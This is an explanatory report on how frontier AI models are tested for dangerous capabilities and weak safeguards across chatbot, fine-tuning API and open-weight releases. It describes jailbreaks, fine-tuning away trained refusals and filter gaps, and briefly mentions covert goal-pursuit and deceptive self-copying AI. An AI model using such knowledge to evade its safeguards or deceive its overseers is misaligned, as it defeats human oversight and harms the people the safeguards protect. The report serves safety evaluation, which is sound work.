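# Testing frontier AI models in the form the public will use: chatbot, fine-tuning API and open weights

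## How is a model released to the public, and who tests it first?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Knowledge that makes such a model useful to a pharmacologist can also help a poisoner, and a thief can use it to find the same security flaws that a software company would use it to find. Several groups therefore examine a new model before its public release. The company's own staff do much of this work, and outside specialists do some. Governments, beginning with Britain's in 2023, have also set up bodies that test models for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop misuse.

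Companies release models in three main ways. They let people use the model through a chatbot or similar service, let customers retrain it, or publish it as a file that anyone can download. These forms differ a good deal in how much control the company keeps. One principle for government testing is that testers should examine a model in the form the public will get.

### The model and the system around it

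A model, in the narrow sense, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model responds to text or images in the way its makers want. Whatever the model can do afterwards is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who has both.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It needs far less data than the original training. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning as a service, suggests it for customers with about 100 labelled examples or more. Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights or, more cheaply, only a small set of them. Companies also use training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this learned behaviour is stored in the weights, further training can weaken it.

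People rarely use a bare model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network, from the system, an application that combines that network with an interface, data feeds and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems, and the risks vary between them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the model as the engine and the system as the whole product, including any tools the model can operate. It gives the example of a model that makes things up, which may invent a historical fact when used on its own or a refund policy when used in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot can also issue payments, it may process the wrong refund.

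Trained refusals are the only safeguard against misuse that is part of the model itself. The others belong to the system around it: filters on what the user sends and what the model sends back, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and the company's power to ban an account. If someone copies the weights to another computer, the copy keeps the trained refusals but has none of the other safeguards.

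### Served models: the chatbot and the ordinary API

Most people use a frontier model through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which sends their text to the company's computers, where the model runs and produces an answer. Software developers usually use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, the latest model in the developer documentation that accompanies OpenAI's *Changelog*, is a current example of a model available this way. Developers can build a new system around the model by writing standing instructions for it, connecting it to tools and adding a different interface.

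The ordinary API gives its users a lot more freedom than the chatbot does. But the weights never leave the company's control in either case, so the two can be grouped as ways of reaching a served model.

The company controls a served model for as long as it runs the service. Requests and answers pass through its machines, so it can record and filter them and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. If testers find a new way around a filter, the company can repair the filter within weeks, and every user gets the repair without doing anything.

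OpenAI can also switch the model off, though it cannot take back answers that users have already saved. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and sometimes only two weeks for a preview, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. It will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from the API on 11 December 2026.

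### Fine-tuning APIs

A fine-tuning API lets customers train their own version of a model while the company keeps the weights. Google offers this for some of its Gemini models. The customer prepares a file of examples, uploads it to Google's storage, picks a base model and starts the job. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the job finishes, the customer gets an address for sending requests to the new model, which still runs on Google's computers.

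The simplest kind of tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Google also offers preference tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one. In a third method, reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts each task several times and a scoring rule written by the customer rewards the best attempt. This method often works with only a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that support it. Tuning lets the customer decide what counts as a good answer, a decision mostly made by the company when the model is released as a chatbot.

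After releasing a model through a fine-tuning API, the company can still do everything it can do with a served model. It can also inspect customers' training data, reject a dataset or shut down a tuned model. Companies may not inspect tuning jobs closely, though. Google, for example, lets customers protect their jobs with encryption keys that the customers manage. The company also no longer knows exactly which model it is running, since there may be thousands of tuned versions, each created after the original was tested.

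A company can also withdraw fine-tuning access while it continues to serve the model, as OpenAI is now doing. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Other firms are moving the opposite way. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a service that lets people fine-tune models with a few lines of code. It marked the service's first anniversary in October with *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

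### Open weights

In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and has made its weights public, according to the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anyone who downloads such a model can run it on their own or rented machines, fine-tune it on any data, study its internal workings and share copies.

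Here the company's control ends with the download. It does not see what people ask the model or what they train it on. It has no account to ban. It can publish a better-protected version next month, but nobody has to switch, and if it deletes the file from its own website the existing copies go on working. Trained refusals do travel with the weights, though a user who dislikes them can try to train them away. (The same company may also offer the model as a chatbot. People who use it there are using a served model, with whatever filters the company has added, so one model can be out in two access modes at once.)

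Recent open-weight models are too capable for testers to safely ignore. Britain's AI Security Institute reports on its website that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking-related abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term implies more than the company has released. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and programmers can use it to see how the program works and to rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished program. Someone who has them can run and alter the model, but usually can't recreate it from scratch because they lack the training data and much of the code that produced it. The licence may also restrict what they do with the model. "Open weight" is more precise because it refers only to what the company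 has released. People still use the terms loosely, though. Hurel and colleagues exclude "open source models" from their study, then a page later define open models by their downloadable weights.

### Two questions for testers

Testers run two kinds of test on a new model. A capability test measures what the model can do at its best, for example whether it can break into a computer network or find the mistake in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the model to give help that its makers want it to withhold.

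When a chatbot refuses a request, the tester learns something about its safeguards but nothing about its underlying skill. A chatbot that declines to write an attack on a bank's server may be unable to write it, or it may be able to but have learned to decline. To get around this problem, companies frequently give US government testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

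A failed safeguard can also be mistaken for evidence of a dangerous capability. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A successful one may yield three pages of confident instructions that would not work. The safeguard has failed, but the model had little dangerous knowledge for it to block, and it takes an expert reader or an experiment to tell.

The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities, an effort called elicitation. For example, a model might solve 20 of 50 hacking exercises when a tester pastes in each exercise and marks the first answer. With a command line to run its own code and ten attempts at each exercise, it might solve 30. After some fine-tuning on similar exercises, it might solve 35. All three figures are correct measurements, but each shows only that the model can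 do *at least* this much, and a patient criminal could still do better than the tester. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for the government's own testing body, calls this shortfall the "evaluation-capability gap" and lists closing it as one of the body's research tasks.

Safeguard tests have a similar limit. If a team looks for a jailbreak for two weeks and finds none, it has shown only that the safeguards can withstand two weeks of that team's work. Another team might find one, or the same team might with a third week. The department acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's capabilities or guarantee that its safeguards work.

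### The government testers

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, most tests of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. A small field of independent testers has since developed alongside the companies' own teams. Hurel and colleagues mention METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend; and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Judging whether a model would really help someone build a weapon may require knowledge that the state keeps secret, and the department argued that only governments can run tests of that sort.

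The American body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, but much of its published work carries the older initials. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it focuses on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also examines foreign models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for hidden backdoors, among other things.

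CAISI is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from the model's help.

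The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tested 30 models in its first two years. Its founding paper gave it a wider list of risks than CAISI has. The list includes help with cyber crime and with biological or chemical weapons, harms to society such as large-scale manipulation, weak safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system that deceives them or copies itself.

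Neither CAISI nor UK AISI licenses models, so a company can launch one without a certificate from either. UK AISI has said from the start that it will not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one. It also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill may be declining. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' newest models.

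## What does testing a model as the public will get it mean, and why do it?

As-deployed testing means testing a model with the same access and safeguards that its users will have. If a company plans to offer a chatbot, the testers use the chatbot with its filters and account rules in force. If it plans to offer a fine-tuning API, they also upload their own training data and test the resulting models. If it plans to publish the weights, they assume that somebody will remove the trained refusals, so they remove them themselves before measuring what the model can do.

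The testers have an ordinary user's access, but they use it to try whatever a determined criminal could, such as disguising requests, using dozens of accounts, or uploading a harmful training file that looks harmless.

### Why a chatbot test says little about open weights

A little notation makes the reasoning easier to check. Let A(m) be the set of all the things a user can do to the model in access mode m. For a chatbot, this is not much more than typing messages, uploading files and opening new accounts. For open weights, it includes changing the weights in any way at all. A plan is a series of actions from A(m), and it costs some amount of money, time and skill. Let S(p) be the model's score on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, when somebody follows plan p. The worst case in mode m for an attacker with budget b is then:

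W(m, b) = the highest S(p) among all plans p that use only actions in A(m) and cost no more than b

Let T be the best score among the plans the testers try within that budget. Like any capability score, T is a minimum, so it can equal W but can't exceed it. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), a response to draft American guidance, calls test performance a "lower-bound". It cites a study in which changing only the prompt formatting moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

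Now suppose that everything a chatbot user can do is also open to someone who has the weights, at no greater cost. Having more plans to choose from cannot lower the maximum, so:

T(chatbot) ≤ W(chatbot, b) ≤ W(open weights, b)

The chatbot test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case for open weights, but not an upper bound. If testers can get a working attack out of the chatbot, somebody with the weights can get it too. But a low score may be due to the chatbot's filters, which people who download the weights won't have.

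If the worst case for open weights were low, it would also be low for the chatbot, and one test would settle both. But for open weights too, testers know only T, not W. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes fine-tuning on custom data as a way to get a "more reliable upper-bound" on a model's abilities. Fine-tuning does bring T closer to W, but the result is still, strictly speaking, a lower bound, because someone with better data might get further.

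### Where the access modes do not nest

The argument assumes that each wider mode includes everything in the narrower ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the options in an order that suggests this: an app, an API, a fine-tuning API, downloadable weights, and finally a release that includes the training data and code. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn against reading too much into such a scale, because a model's uses need not grow steadily as a company shares more of its parts.

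A chatbot may have features that the bare weights lack, such as web search, memory of earlier conversations and the ability to run code. Someone who downloads the weights can build substitutes, so testers should give an open-weight model the tools that a competent user would. Some features, such as a company's private search index, may have no good substitute. An attacker with little money might also get more out of the chatbot than the weights, because a subscription is cheap and running a very large model takes expensive hardware.

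Even an ordinary API can give different results from the chatbot version of the same model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the chatbot and API versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They switched off web search and other tools or, where this wasn't possible in Gemini, told the model not to search. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on a test of commonsense reasoning, but GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in the chatbot on a test of social bias, with 93.9% against 91.5%.

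The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot by adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions. The average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average is larger than 3.4 because it covers fewer systems and doesn't let differences in opposite directions cancel out.) None of the benchmarks measured dangerous abilities. Companies also don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Still, the results are a good reason for testers to use the actual product where they can. Testers who can't should at least record how they reached the model.

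### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has trained a model that is good at breaking into computer networks and is considering three ways to release it. Testers give the model 100 simulated break-ins to attempt. They and the company have agreed beforehand that a score above 50 would mean the model could seriously help a criminal who could not break in alone. For each kind of release, the testers have four people for three weeks.

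| Planned release | Score with safeguards on | Score after a jailbreak | Score after fine-tuning | Decision the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3 | 31 | Not available to users | Release, and watch for better jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning API | 3 | 31 | 54 | Keep fine-tuning closed until the company screens training data better, then test again |
| Open weights | 9 | 44 | 72 | Do not publish the weights |

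The company starts from the same weights in every row. The open-weight version scores higher even before anyone retrains it, because its trained refusals are the only safeguard. A jailbreak also works better against it than against the chatbot, where filters catch some of the answers and the operator bans some of the testers' accounts. Fine-tuning through the API raises the score to 54. Testers with the weights on their own machines can use training data that the API would have rejected, and they reach 72.

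A government that had seen only the chatbot's score of 31 might have approved the open-weight release, which scored 72. One that had seen only the 72 might have blocked the chatbot, even though nobody using it had scored above 31.

The score of 72 isn't quite enough to judge an open-weights release either, because the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds to what is already possible, depends on which models are already public. If another company published a model last spring that scores 70 on the same exercises, criminals can already download that one, so the marginal risk may be small. If the best published model scores 35, the marginal risk is large.

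### The case for matching the test to the release

The risk from a product depends on how its model, refusals and filters work together, so testers who examine each part separately can miss a gap between them. A filter might check every answer for attack code but fail to recognise the code when the model writes it in an unusual format. Testers are likely to find this kind of fault only if they attack the finished product.

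The principle also helps testers decide where to spend their time. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said when it began testing that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. If testers know how a company will release a model, they can skip plans that no user could carry out. They can save their longest and most aggressive work for open weights, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

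Testing a model as the public will get it is also fairer to companies. If the decision about a chatbot depended on the model's score with every safeguard removed, a company with excellent filters would do no better than a company with none, and neither would have much reason to pay for filters. Users could also lose out if a government restricted fine-tuning because of dangers that arise only when people hold the weights. Kembery and colleagues count unnecessary restrictions as a real harm, and give the example of people who need fine-tuning to make a model work well in a language with little training data.

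The principle places the heaviest burden on open-weight developers, because their users can do the most with the model. Some people think this is unfair, and Stanford HAI asked the American drafters to state that their guidance should not discourage open releases without evidence of marginal risk. The heavier burden is compatible with that request as long as testers compare the model, with its safeguards removed, to what people can already download, as in the example.

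Testing a model as the public will get it covers only the access that the company means to give. It leaves out theft of the weights of a model released as a chatbot, and companies themselves may object to that omission. The resulting score also doesn't separate the strength of the filters from the ability of the model, and a company choosing its next release would want to know both.

### Where the idea comes from

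Parts of the idea appear in official documents from 2024 onwards. In February of that year, the AI Safety Institute said that it chose which models to test partly by their "expected accessibility", and that it would consider both openly released systems and those with access controls. The institute did not say that the form of release should also determine the test.

American officials came closer to that in July. In a report on open-weight models, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government standardise its testing methods, but added that they might vary with a model's "contexts of use". Meanwhile, in the first draft of its guidance on model misuse, which Stanford HAI quotes, NIST told developers to work out what an attacker could do with the weights and with other tools attached.

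*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's look back on its first year of testing, lists the opening of a fine-tuning API among the changes after release that could call for a new test. The institute was treating a new way to access a model as a new risk, even when the underlying model had not changed. It also wanted to test more than the deployed version, so it asked companies for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, and for the ability to switch safeguards off.

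In December 2024, Kembery and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to manage the different kinds of access. They recommended that, within six months, testing bodies start measuring how each kind affects a model's dangerous abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks.

The closest official text came a month later, in the second draft of the American guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the code and weights, and to find the lowest level at which a team of hired attackers succeeds. In the invented example, this would be the fine-tuning API, the first release to pass 50. NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product, and recording the level of access and estimated risk for each planned release.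 It warns in an appendix that fine-tuning APIs can weaken safeguards.

Together, these passages cover the whole principle, but NIST does not state it as a rule. Most of the advice is for developers to "consider", and all of it is voluntary. The guidance is also still a draft. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, shows no final version.

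As of December 2026, no published official document appears to state the rule for all three access modes together. The framework for testing models before release that the US government completed in August might state it, but a month later Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described its contents as secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the underlying executive order gives no public definition of the models it covers, and that the benchmark for identifying them is classified. What has leaked doesn't suggest such a rule. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies, although the rule would have testers examine open-weight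 models hardest.

### When to test again

The first practical difficulty is that a test matches a release only on the day of the test. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The company described this as a step on the "path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Someone who tested that release as its users had it would have been testing a model used by a small, vetted group. Weeks later, millions of unvetted people might be using the same model through the same kind of access.

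In terms of the earlier notation, a model needs a new test when a change adds something to A(m), makes a dangerous plan cheaper, or raises an existing plan's score. It also needs one when it reaches people who are better funded or more hostile than the earlier users, because in that case the testers' budget b was too small.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists changes such as a new fine-tuning API, new tools such as web search, further training for a specialised field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Any of the last three could matter even if the access mode stays the same. If the company in the invented example let its chatbot run code, the score after a jailbreak might rise from 31 to 52, and the company could no longer justify releasing it.

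Other triggers for retesting lie outside the company's control. Someone may publish a new jailbreak or build a better agent framework, the software that lets a model work through a long task step by step. Either would let users do more with the same model. Testers won't hear about every such discovery, so Stanford HAI also recommended reassessing released models periodically.

A change that only removes options, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning, needs no new test, although customers' existing tuned models still need monitoring for as long as they run. New safeguards should reduce the risk, but if a company adds a filter because the last test went badly, its decision to release now depends on that filter. NIST therefore suggests that developers consider having attackers test the model again with the new safeguards in place.

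Companies change their products too often for testers to repeat several weeks of work each time. The AI Security Institute has described a three-tier system, which it called an ideal still in progress. The first tier is automated tests that take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks attacking the model by hand. Only a large jump in ability or a serious finding leads to the third tier, which can take several weeks and may include experiments with human volunteers. However, a shorter test may miss a change that should have triggered a longer one, and the institute said it did not yet know how often this would happen.

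Testers can avoid some repeat work by asking about later releases at the start. If a company expects to open a fine-tuning API in March and publish the weights in September, they can test for all three modes at once and give a separate answer for each. NIST also suggests that developers consider releasing a model through an API first, to learn how people use it before publishing the weights. That's sensible, but experience with an API, like tests of one, can't set an upper limit on what people could do with the weights. After six months without serious incidents, the company would know only that few people did serious damage while its filters were running, or at least that it noticed little.

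After a company publishes a model's weights, it can use new test results to warn defenders and to decide about the next model, but it can't take the weights back. So when deciding whether to publish, it has to allow for techniques that don't exist yet. NIST calls this allowance a margin of safety and recommends a larger one where the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. The margin for a chatbot has to last until the company can repair its filters, while the margin for published weights has to last as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

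## What should be tested when the company serves the model as a chatbot?

A chatbot user reaches the model only through the company's service, so testers should attack the whole service. The best-documented recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also released the same model to a small group of selected customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The two have identical weights, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the system around the model.

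### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

The company first applies its account rules, which can require a payment card, limit how many messages an account sends, or shut out whole countries. Anthropic, for example, prohibits use of its products from within China (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). The service then places the user's message after a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions for every conversation. Anthropic used Fable 5's system prompt to make the model more careful with questions about illegal drugs, for instance.

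The automatic filters should also be tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage filter against hacking. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the service uses both results to determine whether to block it.

If no filter blocks the request, the model answers or declines, as it learned to do in training. The filters can also block an answer the model has begun writing. When they do, a Fable 5 user usually gets a reply from Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, with a notice about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

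Monitoring continues after the user has received the answer. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models so its staff can find attacks spread over many requests.

Testers can easily overlook that the chatbot hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks despite that model's usual safeguards. A user stopped by the filters may therefore still get help from this weaker model. Anthropic ran some of its launch tests in a mode that blocks requests without handing them to Opus 4.8. That mode is sensible for testing the filters, but a test of the product has to count Opus 4.8's answers too.

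### What to hold fixed

The result of a safeguard test applies only to the configuration the testers used. For a chatbot, testers should keep everything the company controls as it will be at launch and vary only what a user can vary. Users control more through the ordinary API, so testers should hold fewer parts fixed there.

| Part of the service | Chatbot test | Ordinary API test |
|---|---|---|
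| System prompt | The company's launch version | Testers write their own |
| Tools | Those the chatbot offers | Any that a developer could connect |
| Conversation | Typed into the product | Testers can automate, edit and restart it |
| Filters | Launch settings | Launch settings |
| Account rules | Those for an ordinary user | Those for an ordinary developer |

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 show how much the configuration matters. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. The model responded harmfully to 3.06% of them through the API without a system prompt, and to 1.49% in the chatbot. But the chatbot also refused 0.49% of harmless requests, compared with 0.01% through the API. Testing only the API would have overstated the chatbot's rate of harmful responses and missed nearly all of its unnecessary refusals.

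Anthropic describes these results as a snapshot, because it updates system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. If a company repairs a filter halfway through a two-week test, the testers have tested two products for a week each. Testers should record the date and settings of each attempt and ask the company to report any changes.

Account bans are awkward to test because a banned tester can't continue. The company can exempt the testers, but it should still log when it would have banned each account. Otherwise the test will only measure the service without one of its safeguards.

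### What to measure

The most common measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers tried to get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They succeeded in 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required an attack that nobody had used before.

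That is a large improvement, but it was measured on two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, its group of simulated attackers. His talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), described a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. That 30-fold gap between subjects is nearly as large as the gap between the two generations. A figure for expert hours therefore means little unless the testers also name the subject.

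Testers should also find out how many different requests the jailbreak works on. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task, so an attacker who needs help with ten steps may have to find ten jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

A jailbreak matters only if the answers it produces are good enough to help somebody. The institute reported that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For its tests of Fable 5, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that two of its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The automated attacker completed 5% of these tasks with Fable 5, compared with 73% with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8.

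Testers should also check what an attacker could obtain before the filters flag an attempt. On a benchmark in which models try to build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but took 27 turns on average to do so.

Testers should measure how fast the company notices an attack and repairs the weakness. Anthropic expects Fable 5's filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and says it wants any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them at scale. This plan depends on detection as much as on strong filters. If the company takes one day to notice a working jailbreak and three more to repair the weakness, the attacker has four days to use it. The safeguard results in the Fable 5 system card don't include a detection time, so outsiders can't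 judge whether Anthropic would catch a jailbreak soon enough.

### The newest results

UK AISI has published, or allowed others to publish, several figures for expert effort.

| System | Subject | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
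| Newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | Hacking tips |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, single questions | A few hours | Answers to offensive questions |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, tasks with many steps | About 2 more days | Some steps, no reliable completion |

The ChatGPT result comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the Fable 5 results come from the institute's statement in Anthropic's system card. The table does not show a trend, because the tests covered different subjects and the testers were trying to get different results. UK AISI warns against comparing its Fable 5 times with those from other tests, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

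Other teams had less success with Fable 5 or with Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards. A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and Fable 5 complied with none, though UK AISI got answers to questions of that kind within hours. A test with known jailbreaks is worth running after every update because it catches old weaknesses that have returned, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an expert willing to invent a new jailbreak.

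CAISI also examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, before and after Anthropic strengthened them. The only published result is a sentence in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". No testing hours or success rates have been published for others to check. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

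Testers can't infer the strength of a new model's safeguards from its general ability. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, it found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). The institute attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into defence.

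### Why no failures doesn't mean no risk

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

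Even a rate of 0.1% is high if an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If each attack on a service has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 300 test attacks would all fail about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). An attacker who then tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for jailbreaks in a private and a public competition. In the private one, testers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. That result is still consistent with a success rate of about 0.15% per attempt, which would give an attacker with 1,000 attempts a 78% chance of at least one success. The public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two narrow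 jailbreaks succeeded, or one per 50,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 2% chance of success.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of real attacks. If 300 attempts consist of 30 rewordings of each of 10 ideas, the testers may have closer to 10 independent trials. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can also reuse it, so the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed.

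The competitors also had fewer options than a paying developer. They couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. So the public competition's low success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled API customer could do. Success rates are most useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same set of attempts. The number of hours experts need to get past a filter is a better guide to how well it would hold up against a determined attacker.

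### The Fable 5 case

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a reported jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the decision to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way past the new model's safeguards while testing it, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

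On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

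The public reasons for the order don't quite match. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. In his letter, Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

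The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked. The administration said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.
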